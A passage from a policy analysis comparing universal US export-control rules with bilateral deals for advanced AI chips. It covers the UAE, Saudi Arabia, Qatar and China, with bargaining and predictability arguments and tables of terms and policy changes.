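Other companies in the UAE, including American ones, can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. Each decision is made case by case, based on US security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record of compliance. The law firm Morgan Lewis calls this an "entity-specific approval framework" in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

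Much of the press coverage described military goods, satellites and advanced computing hardware as licence-free for the UAE, but the rule only widens access to licence exceptions, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* notes. The exceptions also cover equipment for desalination, oil and gas, and civil nuclear power, and BIS lifted restrictions on American support for Emirati drone programmes.

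The rule contains no security standard for data centres, whereas the Diffusion Rule set a long list of conditions for their operators. BIS relied instead on the UAE's own export controls, an American export control officer posted there, and older restrictions that still apply to certain buyers and uses. G42 and the American companies may have accepted conditions similar to the Diffusion Rule's in licences or contracts.

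The regulation also omits the investment term. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), reports that the UAE reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments in American AI infrastructure. An exporter therefore breaks no rule by shipping chips to an approved buyer while the UAE falls behind on its investments. To enforce the commitment, Washington would have to change the regulation or pressure the Emirati government.

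BIS explained the upgrade mainly by the UAE's military and commercial ties with the United States. It cited the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in 2024, its trade and investment, and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury. Operation Epic Fury was the name of the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Reuters). BIS also estimated that the upgrade would cut licence applications by about 50 a year, saving $950 in paperwork.

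### Qatar, November 2026

On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a deal with the government of Qatar in which the department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). American companies will operate up to 200,000 of them in data centres in Qatar. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company.

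Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, created QAI. QAI's first public deal was a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield to build and manage AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad, according to Semafor's *Qatar launches $20B AI push to compete with Saudi, UAE* (2025).

The department did not define "advanced chips". The total would be 300,000 H100-equivalents if they are H100s, more than 600,000 if they are GB300s, and higher still if they are Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. The November 2025 approvals were clearer because they stated the quantity in equivalents of a named model. Limiting the number of chips but not their computing power also gives Qatar a reason to wait for the fastest ones.

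Commerce was somewhat more specific about security than it had been a year earlier. The conditions cover physical access, remote access and "know your customer" checks, which require an operator to verify who is renting its computing power. BIS will monitor compliance. Commerce said that earlier deals in the region contained similar requirements, so G42 and Humain probably accepted something close to these terms.

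Part of the protection comes from a universal rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security had announced its controls on remote access a week earlier (*News and Updates*), and they apply in Qatar whatever the bilateral text contains.

It is unclear what Qatar gives in return. The department described the deal as part of a May 2025 economic partnership "worth at least $1.2 trillion". Qatar's news agency, in Gulf Times' *A partnership scales new heights* (2026), counted more than $240 billion in deals announced on the same visit. The two figures may measure different things, and neither government has said how much of either sum depends on chips. Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* (2026) lists "reciprocal investments" among the aims of the AI partnership, but Libnanews' *Qatar et États-Unis signent sur les minerais et l’IA* (2026) noted that the two governments had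 announced no funded project.

The legal form of the chip commitment is also uncertain. The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026) reports that the two governments signed an agreement and a memorandum of understanding on the sidelines of their annual strategic dialogue. Arab News reports that the memorandum covers critical minerals, so the agreement is presumably the document on AI. Commerce's release does not mention this signing, and the Gulf Times account of the dialogue gives no number of chips. The chip commitment may be in the signed agreement or in a separate document.

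Qatar also signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a US-led statement on technology supply chains, and the same dialogue covered missile defence, gas exports and mediation in regional conflicts. The two sides could have traded chips for a concession on one of these subjects without writing it into the AI text.

### The terms side by side

| | Microsoft–G42 (2024) | UAE (2025) | Saudi Arabia (2025) | UAE rule (July 2026) | Qatar (November 2026) |
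|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two companies, in consultation with their governments | US and UAE governments | US and Saudi governments | BIS alone, after talks with the UAE | US Commerce Department and Qatar |
| Chips | None announced | 500,000 a year reported; 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 | 35,000 GB300s approved for Humain | No limit | Up to 300,000 through 2028 |
| Operators | Microsoft | G42 and US companies | Humain | UAE agencies, G42, Core42 and eight US companies | US companies (200,000) and QAI (100,000) |
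| Security conditions | G42 leaves Huawei | "Rigorous", with no details | "Rigorous", with no details | Older limits on buyers and uses | Physical access, remote access, customer checks |
| In return | G42 leaves Huawei | Matching investment in US data centres | General investment pledges | Matching investment, outside the rule | "Reciprocal investments", with no amount |
| Legal form | Private contract | Framework, then licences | Partnership agreement, then licences | US regulation | Agreement, with licences to follow |
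| Unpublished | Text of the contract | Licence conditions; how matching works | Licence conditions; any price for the chips | Any security terms for data centres; meaning of "U.S. companies" | Chip model; detailed conditions; any price for the chips |

Under the terms for all three Gulf states, a state-backed AI company receives chips in its own name, and BIS, not an outside inspector, checks compliance. American cloud companies have a large role in the UAE and Qatar. The published terms include no penalty for a government that breaks its promises, although BIS can refuse further licences.

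The differences between the deals are harder to explain. In November 2025 G42 and Humain got the same number of chips, although the UAE had a detailed framework and the Saudi talks had lagged. A year later Qatar, a much smaller country than Saudi Arabia, got a ceiling more than eight times as high as Humain's. Commerce gave no reason for either decision.

BIS gave a reason for favouring the UAE without explaining why the same reason did not apply to the others. Qatar hosts Al Udeid, the largest US military facility in the Middle East, but its companies still need licences. BIS also published no criteria for choosing the eight American companies on the UAE list, which includes OpenAI and xAI but not Anthropic.

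Some countries get large numbers of chips without any deal. Nvidia said in late November 2026 that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its Blackwell and Rubin chips in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). This figure is a company's plan, unlike the Qatari figure, which is the number a government has permitted. In July 2026 BIS was not enforcing the chip licence requirement for Israel's country group, so Israel had much less need to bargain for access.

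### Conditions on the models

The published terms set no safety conditions on the models that Gulf operators train. Such conditions might require an operator to report large training runs, test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, or stop training if the tests went badly. The published security conditions cover who can access the chips, so a customer who passes the identity check can train any model the law otherwise allows.

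G42, Humain and QAI could all train models that the EU would presume to pose systemic risk, a presumption that applies above 10²⁵ operations. At peak speed, 35,000 GB300s would perform that many operations in less than two days and 10²⁶ in about 17 days. If QAI's 100,000 chips are GB300s, they could reach 10²⁶ in under six days. Real training runs take longer.

The published Gulf terms do not include the Diffusion Rule's limit on training closed models above 10²⁶ operations. That limit concerned who controlled powerful models, not how safe they were, so an American developer could have trained an unsafe model in the United States without violating it.

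The closest thing to a safety condition is the promise of responsible AI in Microsoft's contract with G42, and outsiders cannot tell how specific it is. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET at Georgetown University, argues that the UAE and Saudi partnerships could become prototypes for later American deals if they built transparency, accountability, security and responsible use into the infrastructure. Washington has mostly talked about security. The licences may include conditions on model safety, but the Commerce Department has always described the conditions as security, reporting or customer checks.

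The customer checks could still be a useful starting point. An operator that already has to know who is renting its chips could also report when a customer uses enough of them to train a frontier model. BIS would need to add a reporting threshold and decide who reads the reports.

### How a deal became a rule

The UAE's terms began as a framework between governments, became licences for particular companies, and were published in the Code of Federal Regulations fourteen months later. Publication improved them in some ways, because a cloud company can now look up whether it needs a licence, and an unlisted company can see how to apply and how long the decision should take.

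The result is still not a general rule, because it covers only the UAE. A Saudi company with the same security record as G42 cannot apply under it. A German company needs no approval, although Germany is in the same favoured group. The Commerce Secretary also keeps wide discretion over new applicants, so they cannot predict the decision from the text.

A government can also turn deals into rules by repeating their terms. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals of G42 and Humain as a regulatory precedent, and the Commerce Department then compared Qatar's security terms to those of its neighbours. If BIS published those shared conditions and offered them to any country that could meet them, it would have something close to a universal rule. The leaked draft of March 2026 would have partly done this.

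Rules also lead to deals, since a licence requirement gives the buyer's government a reason to negotiate. G42 may have to negotiate again, because if it has not become a US company by 6 April 2027, it will need fresh approval from the Commerce Secretary to keep buying chips without a licence.

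## Which approach is more predictable?

A company planning a data centre abroad needs to know on what terms it can buy chips, whether those terms will still apply when the building is ready, and how long government approval will take.

Buyers can more easily learn the terms beforehand under a universal rule. A Polish company could have read the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and worked out its allowance up to 2027. A buyer in a country without a deal has no comparable document to read, and a buyer in a country with one may have only a press release. A company named in a deal knows its own terms, probably in more detail than a rule would provide, but its competitors don't know them.

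Publication also has to come early enough for exporters to prepare. BIS gave them 120 days to comply with the Diffusion Rule after publishing it. It released the November 2026 rule on 15 November, giving exporters to Malaysia or Brazil four days' notice of a new licence requirement that took effect on the 19th. Morrison Foerster notes a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way.

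Whether the terms last is a harder question, and economists have a standard argument about it.

### Why a government reopens its terms

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government does worse by choosing the best policy afresh at every moment than by sticking to a rule. This holds even if the government means well and has good information, because people act now on what they expect it to do later.

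"Rules Rather than Discretion" uses the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, and nobody will if people are sure it will never pay for dams. But once houses are there, protecting them is the sensible choice. People foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for dams.

The same problem puts investors off data centres. Suppose a company plans a $10 billion data centre, spending $6 billion on chips and $4 billion on land, buildings and power. It expects to earn $13 billion over the centre's life after running costs, for a profit of $3 billion. Before construction starts, the exporting government can demand at most $3 billion for a licence, because the company would abandon the project if asked for more.

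Two years later the company has spent the $4 billion and needs its chips. The chips will earn $7 billion more than they cost, so the company would pay up to $7 billion rather than abandon the site. If the government demands $5 billion, the company will pay and lose $2 billion overall, because refusing would mean losing the full $4 billion. A company that expects this doesn't build, and the government gets neither the payment nor the data centre.

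The example exaggerates the danger somewhat. An owner could sell the building or fill it with older chips, and a government that demands too much from one investor deters the next. But owners replace chips every few years, and each replacement gives the government another chance to demand more.

Kydland and Prescott used "rule" to mean a policy that the government cannot easily change. They suggested that Congress might write economic policy rules into law and have them take effect only after a two-year delay. The Diffusion Rule hardly fits that definition, since BIS halted it with a press release. Their argument favours universal rules over deals only if the rules are harder to change than the deals.

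It also leaves out the risk that a new government will have different aims, which is what ended the Diffusion Rule. Washington did not wait for companies to invest under the rule and then demand more from them.

### What certainty was worth to Chinese exporters

The best evidence that lasting terms matter comes from trade in ordinary goods. From 1980 the US charged Chinese goods the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries, but the president had to renew this treatment every year, and Congress could overturn the renewal. The House of Representatives voted to overturn it several times in the 1990s. If China had lost this treatment, the average tariff on its goods would have jumped from about 4% to about 31%, based on rates that Congress set in 1930.

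China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and the United States made its low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent. The tariffs that Chinese exporters paid hardly changed, but they no longer faced an annual threat of higher ones.

Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão used this in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017). Their theory is that a firm has to spend money up front to enter a foreign market, so it will wait if it thinks a tariff might soon wipe out its profits. To separate this effect from everything else happening in China, they used differences in the threat across products, since some goods would have faced an enormous tariff increase and others almost none. If uncertainty had been holding firms back, exports should have grown fastest in the industries that had stood to lose the most, after allowing for changes in actual tariffs and transport costs.

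Handley and Limão estimated that the reduced threat of a trade war accounted for over a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. They also estimated that it benefited American consumers as much as a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points.

The size of the estimate depends on the model behind it, and China was also reforming its own trade rules in those years. But the basic comparison is convincing. A data centre fits the theory better than most exports because so much of its cost comes before any revenue.

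The uncertainty may not affect all chip buyers in the same way. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, said in Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* that existing shipments looked broadly normal and the uncertainty was about future plans. Some companies were holding back investment, while others were hurrying to make money before Washington changed its policy. Southeast Asia attracted more than $55 billion of investment in 2025 despite the uncertainty, or partly because of it.

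Rushing to get chips before a new restriction makes sense if it applies only to future shipments, because chips already installed are unaffected. The November 2026 rule weakened that reasoning because it also covers installed chips. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind.

### US policy since January 2025

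The table lists the main changes in American policy on who may buy advanced chips.

| Date | Change | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the Diffusion Rule | Regulation |
| Early February 2025 | BIS pauses many licence reviews | Internal decision |
| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip in China | Notice to the company |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS stops the Diffusion Rule before companies have to comply | Press release |
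| 15 May 2025 | The United States and the UAE sign a chip framework | Deal |
| July 2025 | Washington promises to license the H20 after all | Assurance to the company |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to hand over 15% of their revenue from these sales | Deal with companies |
| 29 September 2025 | BIS extends its blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies | Regulation |
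| 10 November 2025 | BIS suspends that extension for a year, after a truce with China | Regulation |
| 19 November 2025 | Commerce approves chips for G42 and Humain | Announcement |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to China | Social media post |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS opens H200 sales to case-by-case review | Regulation |
| 13 March 2026 | BIS withdraws its draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule | Withdrawal |
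| 31 May 2026 | BIS clarifies the rules for Chinese-owned companies abroad | Guidance |
| 10 July 2026 | BIS eases controls for the UAE | Regulation |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access, adds five countries and removes most of the Diffusion Rule | Regulation |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce announces a deal with Qatar | Deal |

This list has 17 changes in 22 months, or about one every six weeks. Only six were regulations, so an exporter who read only the regulations would have missed most of the changes. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found BIS "relatively inactive" over the first year and a half of the administration, but much of the policy came through other channels.

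### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to stay just under the limits that BIS set in 2023. Its TPP is 2,368, about a seventh of the H100's. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the chip would need a licence. A few days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for inventory it could no longer sell.

In practice, the requirement lasted three months. In July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. Tom's Hardware (2025) reported that H20 applications were among those stuck in a backlog at the Commerce Department. In August, Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of the licensed chips in China. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

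The legal basis for the revenue share was weak. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. When Nvidia reported its results in late August, the government had still not published a regulation implementing the arrangement.

By then Chinese regulators had objections too. They questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the following quarter.

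In December 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, and almost seven times the 2,368 TPP of the chip Washington had blocked eight months earlier.

BIS put the decision into a regulation that took effect on 15 January 2026. An exporter can get case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 if it meets several conditions (Federal Register, 2026). Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of total shipments to American customers. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment. The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States that January, so Chinese customers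 cannot plan on getting the next generation.

The government collects its 25% through an import tariff. Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan to the United States for testing, and the tariff is due there before the chips go on to China. This avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least formally.

American permission then came quickly. According to records from a House committee, BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

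The delay was now on the Chinese side. Beijing let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent that August, under import licences that it issues case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence covers up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them must stay outside the mainland. American policy conflicts with this requirement, because BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants these chips for a site outside China. Hong Kong is one place that satisfies both governments, because it is outside the mainland but US export law counts it as part of China.

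Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had left these sales out of its forecast.

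According to the same AsiaOne report, about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval. That is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion sales figure. If Nvidia had sold all of them for that amount, each would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia has not yet counted most of those chips as sales, or the Hong Kong figure is too high. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of what BIS approved.

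In December 2026 a Chinese company may hold an American licence for 100,000 chips and have received about 10,000. The episode counts against deals, because the terms changed repeatedly within a year. It also shows that either government can stop the trade under a deal, a weakness that a rule made by one state has to a lesser degree. But Beijing could have blocked imports under any American policy, and had its own reason to, since it wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology.

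### How long does permission take?

Exporters apply to BIS for a licence, and BIS may refer the application to other departments. Those departments have 30 days to give an opinion, and two committees settle disagreements in turn. The regulations require BIS to decide or pass the case to the president within 90 days, although the count can pause while the applicant answers questions.

BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal year 2023, taking 38 days on average. In calendar year 2025 it processed about 30,500, taking 62 days on average. BIS points out that 62 days is well under 90, and that the government shut down for 43 days that year.

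In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the committee's senior Democrat attributes the slowdown to the loss of about 20% of the Commerce Department's staff, and possibly to Kessler's habit of holding applications for his own review. But the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, before the administration changed, so most of the increase must have other causes.

But an average over all applications says little about advanced chips, and it covers only the applications that BIS finished. Those still waiting don't appear in it. Surveys of exporters give a much worse picture:

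- Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited 76 days on average in the first half of 2025 for licences to ship to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).
- In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of 31 technology exporters, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days and 33% of more than 300.
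- The US-China Business Council (2026) found that some members' applications had been pending for one to two years. Only 30% of respondents thought that BIS largely kept to its own procedures and timelines.

These groups lobby for faster licensing, and the companies with the longest waits are the most likely to answer a survey. CSIS says its sample leans towards semiconductors, so the results are a poor guide to licensing in general but more useful for chips.

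Applicants also can't predict when licence reviews will stall. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that BIS began pausing many reviews around 5 February 2025, and that an industry official with more than two decades' experience had never seen a similar halt. By contrast, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales. If both reports are right, a Chinese internet company with the president's backing could have received its licence sooner than a Japanese factory with an ordinary order.

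Bilateral deals also involve delays. The United States and the UAE signed their framework on 15 May 2025, and the Commerce Department announced G42's licence on 19 November, 188 days later. Humain, which placed its order during Trump's visit to Riyadh, waited about as long. Microsoft had its licences for the UAE by September. G42's licence covered 35,000 chips, about a third of what the company would reportedly receive in a year, so after six months most of the promised supply still had no publicly known licence.

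Tom's Hardware blames the matching-investment terms, because officials had to negotiate each case and could not work from a standard template.

A universal rule can exempt most buyers from the licensing queue, as the Diffusion Rule did for partner countries and small orders. The March 2026 draft would instead have sent nearly every sale in the world through an agency already struggling with 30,500 applications a year.

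### The case for deals

Universal rules have been less durable than bilateral deals. Companies knew the Diffusion Rule in great detail, but it ended two days before they had to comply. BIS withdrew the next attempt at a universal rule before publishing it. The UAE's bilateral terms have held since May 2025 and have improved twice, through licences in November 2025 and a regulation in July 2026. Microsoft's contract with G42 survived a change of US president.

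Self-interest is a reasonable explanation. The UAE wants chips, the United States wants investment and influence in the Gulf, and American companies want the sales, so each has something to lose if the arrangement fails. Few parties had a similar stake in the Diffusion Rule. It gave partner countries little they did not already have, the middle group resented it, and chip makers expected to lose sales. In April 2025, seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary to withdraw it, as Jenner & Block noted. The H200 arrangement also fits this explanation, because it stalled when Beijing decided the imports did not serve its interests.

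The time-inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott described is also less severe when the two sides keep dealing with each other. The UAE's investments in American data centres will take years, and Washington would risk losing the later ones if it demanded more in return for chips halfway through.

However, this evidence is thin, because the Gulf deals have existed for less than two years, all under the president who made them and has good reason to keep them. They have not yet been through a change of administration, which the Diffusion Rule faced within a week of publication. Even G42, the most favoured buyer, can plan only as far as its April 2027 deadline. Morrison Foerster also reports predictions of intense congressional oversight of the administration's approach to chip diversion.

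Some universal controls have lasted as well. BIS has required licences for Chinese-owned companies outside China since 2023, under both presidents, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule outlived the Diffusion Rule that introduced it. Both parties want to keep advanced chips from China's military, and the controls that serve this aim have lasted even though the executive could drop them at any time. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The scandal may have determined the rule's timing, but concerns about remote access were already three years old.

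### Does it matter more whether Congress is behind it?

Congress did not vote on the Diffusion Rule or the Gulf deals. Both rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the president control exports through the Commerce Department. The Act also exempts export rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first. BIS used that exemption in January 2026 to open H200 sales to China immediately.

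Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, Congress's audit agency, whether the May 2025 press release was itself a rule, which BIS would have had to send to Congress before it took effect. The Commerce Department replied that the release only told the public how the department would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed in May 2026, because officials had orders not to enforce the Diffusion Rule against anyone and were acting as though it no longer existed.

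The decision did not bring the rule back. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. GAO took nearly six months to answer, and BIS properly removed most of the rule six months after that.

The Chinese trade case suggests that a vote in Congress can make trade terms more predictable. Chinese exporters could lose their low tariffs each year, depending on a decision in Washington. Congress ended that annual decision with a law in 2000 that made the low tariffs permanent once China joined the WTO. The law covered one country, while the WTO's rules covered all members, so the case doesn't clearly favour either approach, but it does favour terms that a president cannot cancel alone. The protection was limited, and in 2018 President Trump raised tariffs on many Chinese goods under a different law, from 1974. Even so, exporters had about sixteen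 years to recover their investments, and chip buyers would welcome even five.

Congress's backing is less useful when a law sets a target but has no consequence for missing it, as with the 90-day limit on licence decisions. A bill in the U.S. Congress cites the limit, then states in its next section that long delays create uncertainty and cause American exporters to lose business. A deadline would help applicants more if they automatically received a licence when BIS missed it, but no government is likely to accept that for advanced chips.

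Congress could sensibly fix the procedure for chip controls in law, but not the technical thresholds, because chips improve too fast. A statute might require a year's notice before any new licence requirement, and protect chips that a buyer has already installed under a valid licence. This would work equally well with a universal rule or a bilateral deal, and it would address most of the data-centre owner's worry about reopened terms. It would also slow the response to smuggling. With a year's notice of the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies could have kept renting as many chips as they could find in Malaysia until late 2027.

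## Which approach gives the exporting country more leverage?

Each side's leverage in a negotiation depends mostly on what it can get if the talks fail. A Gulf company that cannot get American chips can rent computing power, buy Chinese chips or do without. The United States loses little by refusing the company, as long as Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else.

A buyer will concede at most the difference in value between the deal and the buyer's best alternative. Suppose a data centre with American chips is worth $10 billion to a country and one with Chinese chips is worth $4 billion. The country will concede up to $6 billion for access. If Chinese chips improve until the alternative is worth $8 billion, Washington can get no more than $2 billion. Washington can also make the alternative worse, as BIS tried to do in May 2025 with its warning about Huawei chips.

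### An illustration with three buyers

Suppose, for illustration, that three countries want American chips. Compared with their best alternatives, the large buyer gains $9 billion from access, the medium buyer $6 billion and the small buyer $2 billion. For simplicity, supplying the chips costs the exporter nothing.

Under a universal rule, the exporter makes the same take-it-or-leave-it demand of all three buyers, and each accepts if the demand is no greater than that buyer's gain.

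| Demand | Who accepts | What the exporter earns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | All three | 6 |
| 6 | The large and medium buyers | 12 |
| 9 | The large buyer | 9 |

The exporter does best by demanding 6, which earns it 12. The small buyer refuses and gets no chips.

Under bilateral deals, the exporter bargains with each buyer for a share of that buyer's gain. The gains add up to 17, so the exporter would earn 8.5 with a 50% share and 13.6 with an 80% share. It earns more from deals than from the rule only if its share is more than 12/17, or about 71%. That is a lot to expect, because the standard economic model of bargaining predicts an even split between two equally patient parties.

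However, the exporter earns 12 from the rule only if it sticks to its demand. Once the small buyer refuses, the exporter will be tempted to offer it chips for 2. If it gives in, the other two buyers will hold out for better offers next time. After dropping the Diffusion Rule with a press release, the United States would have trouble convincing buyers that it will not reopen a rule.

An exporter that could make each buyer a separate take-it-or-leave-it offer would do better still and collect all 17. But it would need to know how much each buyer gains, and buyers have an incentive to understate that.

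A published rule can also set different terms for different buyers. The leaked draft of March 2026 would have done this by attaching heavier conditions to larger orders. If large buyers order more chips, a rule with steps of 2, 6 and 9 could yield close to 17 without any negotiation. But some buyers would split their orders to stay on a lower step. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have let them do this through shell companies.

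Three further considerations change the comparison:

- **The cost of negotiating.** If each negotiation costs the exporter 1, three deals earn 17 times its share, minus 3. The exporter then needs 15/17 of each gain, or about 88%, to beat the rule. The cost grows with every extra buyer, while one rule costs about the same to write for three countries as for a hundred.
- **Buyers who act together.** If the large and medium buyers both refuse to pay 6, the exporter earns nothing and has to lower its demand. Buyers could also hold out together against separate deals, but this is harder to organise when they negotiate in private and months apart. A published rule shows everyone the same terms on the same day.
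- **One condition for everyone.** An exporter may want every buyer to accept the same condition, such as a ban on renting chips to Chinese companies. A demand of 6 leaves the small buyer outside the system, where it can get chips from another supplier and ignore the condition. If the exporter wants all three to accept, it can't ask for more than 2, so it earns 6 instead of 12. With separate deals it could impose the condition on everyone and still charge the large buyer more. But the large buyer could then offer a bigger investment in return for a weaker condition.

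### Dealing with buyers one at a time

Serial bilateralism is a strong state's practice of dealing with weaker states one at a time instead of as a group. *The Empire's New Clothes* (Benvenisti and Downs, 2007), the best-known case against it, argues that powerful states keep international law divided into many narrow institutions and agreements, which makes it harder for weaker states to form coalitions across issues. A country that cares most about chips and one that cares most about tariffs could support each other in a broad negotiation, but not if each negotiates separately on a single subject.

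Benvenisti's *International Law in the Age of Bilateralism* explains the mechanism with a game that he and Downs borrowed from the political scientist Barry Weingast. A ruler needs the support of at least one of two citizens to stay in power. The ruler moves first, and can respect both citizens' rights or violate those of one or both. A violation succeeds unless both citizens resist.

In Weingast's game between a ruler and two citizens, the citizens fail to cooperate if they play only once. If they expect to play many times, they may resist together, because resisting once, though it hurts them, can prevent a long series of violations. But another outcome is also stable, in which the ruler and one citizen keep exploiting the other. Weingast thinks this is more likely, because to resist together the citizens must first agree on an outcome that leaves each of them better off than siding with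 the ruler. Benvenisti concludes that a dominant state will try to stop weaker states from seeing their dealings as a repeated game and from settling their differences.

The Gulf deals could discourage the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar from bargaining together, whether or not Washington intends it. Since July 2026 the UAE has had an export status that the other two lack, and it would put that status at risk by joining them in demanding better terms for all three.

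The order of the deals can matter too. Aghion, Antràs and Helpman (2004), in *Negotiating Free Trade*, model a leading country that can bargain with its partners one at a time or all at once. Münster and Reisinger (2026) find that the total gain is largest when the strong party starts with the stronger of two partners, but that the strong party often prefers to start with the weaker one if each deal benefits the other partner.

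Benvenisti thinks dominant states like multilateral institutions as long as they control the agenda, because other members help pay for monitoring and enforcement, but turn to bilateral deals when weaker members start to combine against them. This argument fits rules that states negotiate together better than it fits the Diffusion Rule, which BIS wrote alone. Poland and India could complain about the rule at the same time, but they had no vote and no forum in which to bargain together. An exporter therefore gives up much less leverage by publishing its own rule than by negotiating one with its buyers.

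Benvenisti also expects this kind of bilateralism to be unstable, because people who need predictability for long-term plans will invest in getting it elsewhere. China is one alternative, although he describes its Belt and Road Initiative as a similar system, in which China is at the centre of separate agreements with more than sixty partners. A buyer that can choose between two such systems has a better outside option than one facing a single dominant state.

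### When two-party agreements work better

The UAE got generous terms in July 2026, which one would not expect if it were an exploited buyer. A possible explanation, from Blum (2008) in *Bilateralism, Multilateralism, and the Architecture of International Law*, is that a strong state can be more generous to one weaker partner than to fifty, because it doesn't have to offer everyone else the same terms. BIS would hardly have given the whole middle group what it gave the UAE. Blum also points out that weak states can have bargaining power without a coalition if they have a good alternative, a strong interest in the outcome, or allies in the other country's domestic politics. The Gulf states have such allies in American chip makers, which want the sales.

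Two parties can also agree to bigger changes in behaviour than a large group can. Blum argues that treaties with many members tend to contain vague obligations, because every member has to accept the text. A treaty between two states needs fewer compromises, and each party can more easily watch the other and retaliate. In the chip deals, Washington can retaliate by refusing the next licence. The parties can also adapt the terms over time, which is useful because chips improve every year.

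Blum sees two main dangers in this flexibility. The stronger party can use it to force the weaker one to renegotiate, which is the same problem the data-centre owner faces. Two states may also ignore how their agreement affects others. Egypt and Sudan divided the waters of the Nile in a 1959 treaty that took no account of the eight other countries on the river, and older agreements of this kind now hinder a wider one.

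Blum's distinctions suggest treating the parts of a chip deal separately. An Emirati investment in an American data centre mainly concerns the two countries, so they can sensibly negotiate it bilaterally. A universal rule works better against diversion, because smuggling moves to whichever country has the weakest conditions.

### Four options for Washington

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment compared the alternatives in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, published five days before BIS announced the rule's end. They see three goals in American chip policy: controlling the technology, promoting American products, and gaining leverage over other governments. The Diffusion Rule tried to balance all three.

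| Option | What Washington would do | What they thought could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Country tiers | Sort countries into groups, as the Diffusion Rule did | Complexity, and resentment from partners outside the top group |
| American monopoly | Require licences everywhere and refuse most of them | Lost markets, too little electricity at home, and allies who stop cooperating on controls against China |
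| Repeal without replacement | Return to the older controls, or lift all of them outside embargoed countries | Continued smuggling, data centres moving abroad, and less leverage |
| Bilateral horse-trading | Require licences everywhere and relax them in return for concessions | Too many negotiations, and bad bargains or blocked exports |

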